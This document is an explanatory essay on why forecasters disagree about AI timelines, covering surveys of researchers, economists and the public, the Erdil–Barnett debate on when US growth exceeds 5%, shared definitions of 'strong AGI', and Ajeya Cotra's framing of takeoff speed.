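Forecasters choose a milestone partly because of what they think will follow it. Kokotajlo's group forecasts when AI research will be automated because it expects AI to improve itself from then on until it could overcome most other obstacles. Someone who doubts this would see an automated researcher as one more useful product, and would want to forecast a different milestone.

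*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers. They expected AI to get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI development, and to go gradually from being an assistant to being an autonomous developer, but their predictions diverged after that. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for internal use, in which case the public might not see when AI became an autonomous developer.

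Forecasters who assume a powerful research system still disagree about its effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study of the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts on AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. In scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, so they still thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely. They answered before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which might change their minds.

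The same question arises about the economy. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports on a survey of 69 economists. On average, they gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and can act with the independence of a chief executive. In that scenario, they expected the share of Americans in the labour force to fall from 61.9% to 59.3%, a historic decline that would still leave most people working. Better AI test scores might convince these economists that rapid progress is more likely without much changing their forecast of its effect on the labour force.

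Outside forecasting circles, disagreement about AI's abilities seems to matter more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, where the study was done. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups differ far more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

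In the survey, over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. The gap is partly due to "my current work" meaning different tasks for different people. An engineer and a nurse who agree completely about AI's future abilities should still give different answers.

### When would growth pass 5%?

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, debated when economic growth in the United States would exceed 5% a year. This target leaves much less room for disagreement about definitions. Barnett's median forecast was 10 to 15 years away, around 2035 to 2040, while Erdil's was 30 to 35 years away or more, around 2055 to 2060.

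Both took seriously the view that AI's largest economic effects would come from automating the great mass of routine work, mental and physical, and not from a small number of artificial geniuses. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. If a sector that produces a share *s* of output grows at rate *g* and the rest of the economy grows at 2%, total growth is

*sg* + 2%(1 − *s*)

If the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year, a sector that makes up a tenth of the economy would have to grow by 32% a year to bring overall growth to 5%. If AI affected half the economy, that half would need to grow by only 8%. These figures leave out the possibility that inventions from automated research could speed up every other sector, as people on the *AI 2027* side of the debate expect.

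Erdil and Barnett mainly disagreed about agency, meaning the ability to plan, notice mistakes and carry out ordinary tasks over a long period. Erdil pointed to AI systems that could recall obscure theorems but failed simple puzzles. In one puzzle, a password was hidden in one of ten files. Finding it earned $3, but opening each file cost $1. Finding the password takes five and a half attempts on average, so the sensible choice is not to play, but the models played and lost money.

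Barnett agreed that such failures were real but expected developers to fix them within years. Games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until developers found a method that improved with scale, and he thought only one or two major areas remained. Erdil replied that those advances had taken about a billionfold increase in computing over a decade. If developers could manage only another thousandfold increase by 2030, they might solve just one more area, which might not be agency. He also expected each advance to reveal obstacles nobody had noticed.

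Erdil also made an evolutionary argument. A grandmaster is much better at chess than an average club player, but the two walk and pick up objects about equally well. Evolution has had far longer to perfect movement and everyday planning than abstract reasoning, so movement and planning may be harder to reproduce in machines. On this view, rapid progress in mathematics is a poor guide to when AI will be able to run an office.

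The puzzle results are now old, and models have since improved enormously at exploring unfamiliar environments, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This supports Barnett's expectation that developers could overcome this kind of failure. But OpenAI's low success rates on some of its own infrastructure work suggest that Erdil was right to distinguish puzzles from jobs. Erdil had already shortened his forecast for AI that can do any remote job from about 40 years to about 30, partly because he had underestimated progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. He kept a later date than Barnett's because he saw no comparable trend in agency.

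### Agreement on "strong AGI"

Defining a term precisely can remove a verbal disagreement and reveal a factual one, as Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* shows. In it, both sides agree to use "strong AGI" for systems like "humans in the cloud". They can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

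Under this definition, both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. Until then, when AI automates one part of the research process, another part will become the bottleneck, and people who lose one task will probably find another. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all, and they would regard that as a failure of their framework.

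The remaining dispute is over whether strong AGI will arrive that soon and what it will take to build it. Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030, Lifland 2035 and their co-author Thomas Larsen 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which conflicts with those dates whatever terms are used.

One part of their disagreement is only partly about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. If a system counts as AGI only when it works in the real world, then by definition a laboratory can't create one by itself. But they also make an empirical claim, that AI has to learn from real-world use and that this will slow its progress. *AI 2027* could accept the definition and still dispute that claim.

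Some of this common ground didn't last. In November 2025, all five authors thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The two definitions aren't identical, but an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks would be very close to strong AGI. Both groups had also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, but that would now surprise Kokotajlo and Lifland much more.

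### Milder definitions and longer takeoffs

Forecasters who give a date for AGI often also estimate the length of the "takeoff" from AGI to superintelligence or to a radically changed world. A milder definition of AGI makes the date earlier and the takeoff longer. In *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence), Ajeya Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which makes the takeoff they expect seem longer than it otherwise would.

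Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match a well-educated adult on most tests in 2027, automate all remote work in 2031, and make physical technology advance ten times as fast as before in 2034. One uses "AGI" to mean the 2027 event, and the other uses it to mean the 2031 event.

| | AGI | Transformation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder definition | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Stricter definition | 2031 | 2034 | 3 years |

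The two forecasters agree about everything that will happen, but they use "AGI" to mean different things. As a result, one seems to believe in short timelines and a slow takeoff, and the other in longer timelines and a faster takeoff. Averaging their AGI dates would give 2029, but neither expects anything in particular to happen that year.

Cotra avoids the problem by fixing the starting point and measuring the effect outside AI. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years' worth of progress at the old human pace those fields would make each calendar year.

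On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On the slower view, AI also has to automate the physical work in chipmaking and the rest of its supply chain before the feedback becomes strong, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff, and think automated science would speed up research modestly or merely prevent a slowdown.

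She thinks this is still the main disagreement about AI risk, though it is harder to see now that people on every side say AGI is near. On the fast view, a country with a six-month lead in AI could end up centuries ahead in weapons technology. If AI adds only half a percentage point to economic growth, the same lead would matter far less.
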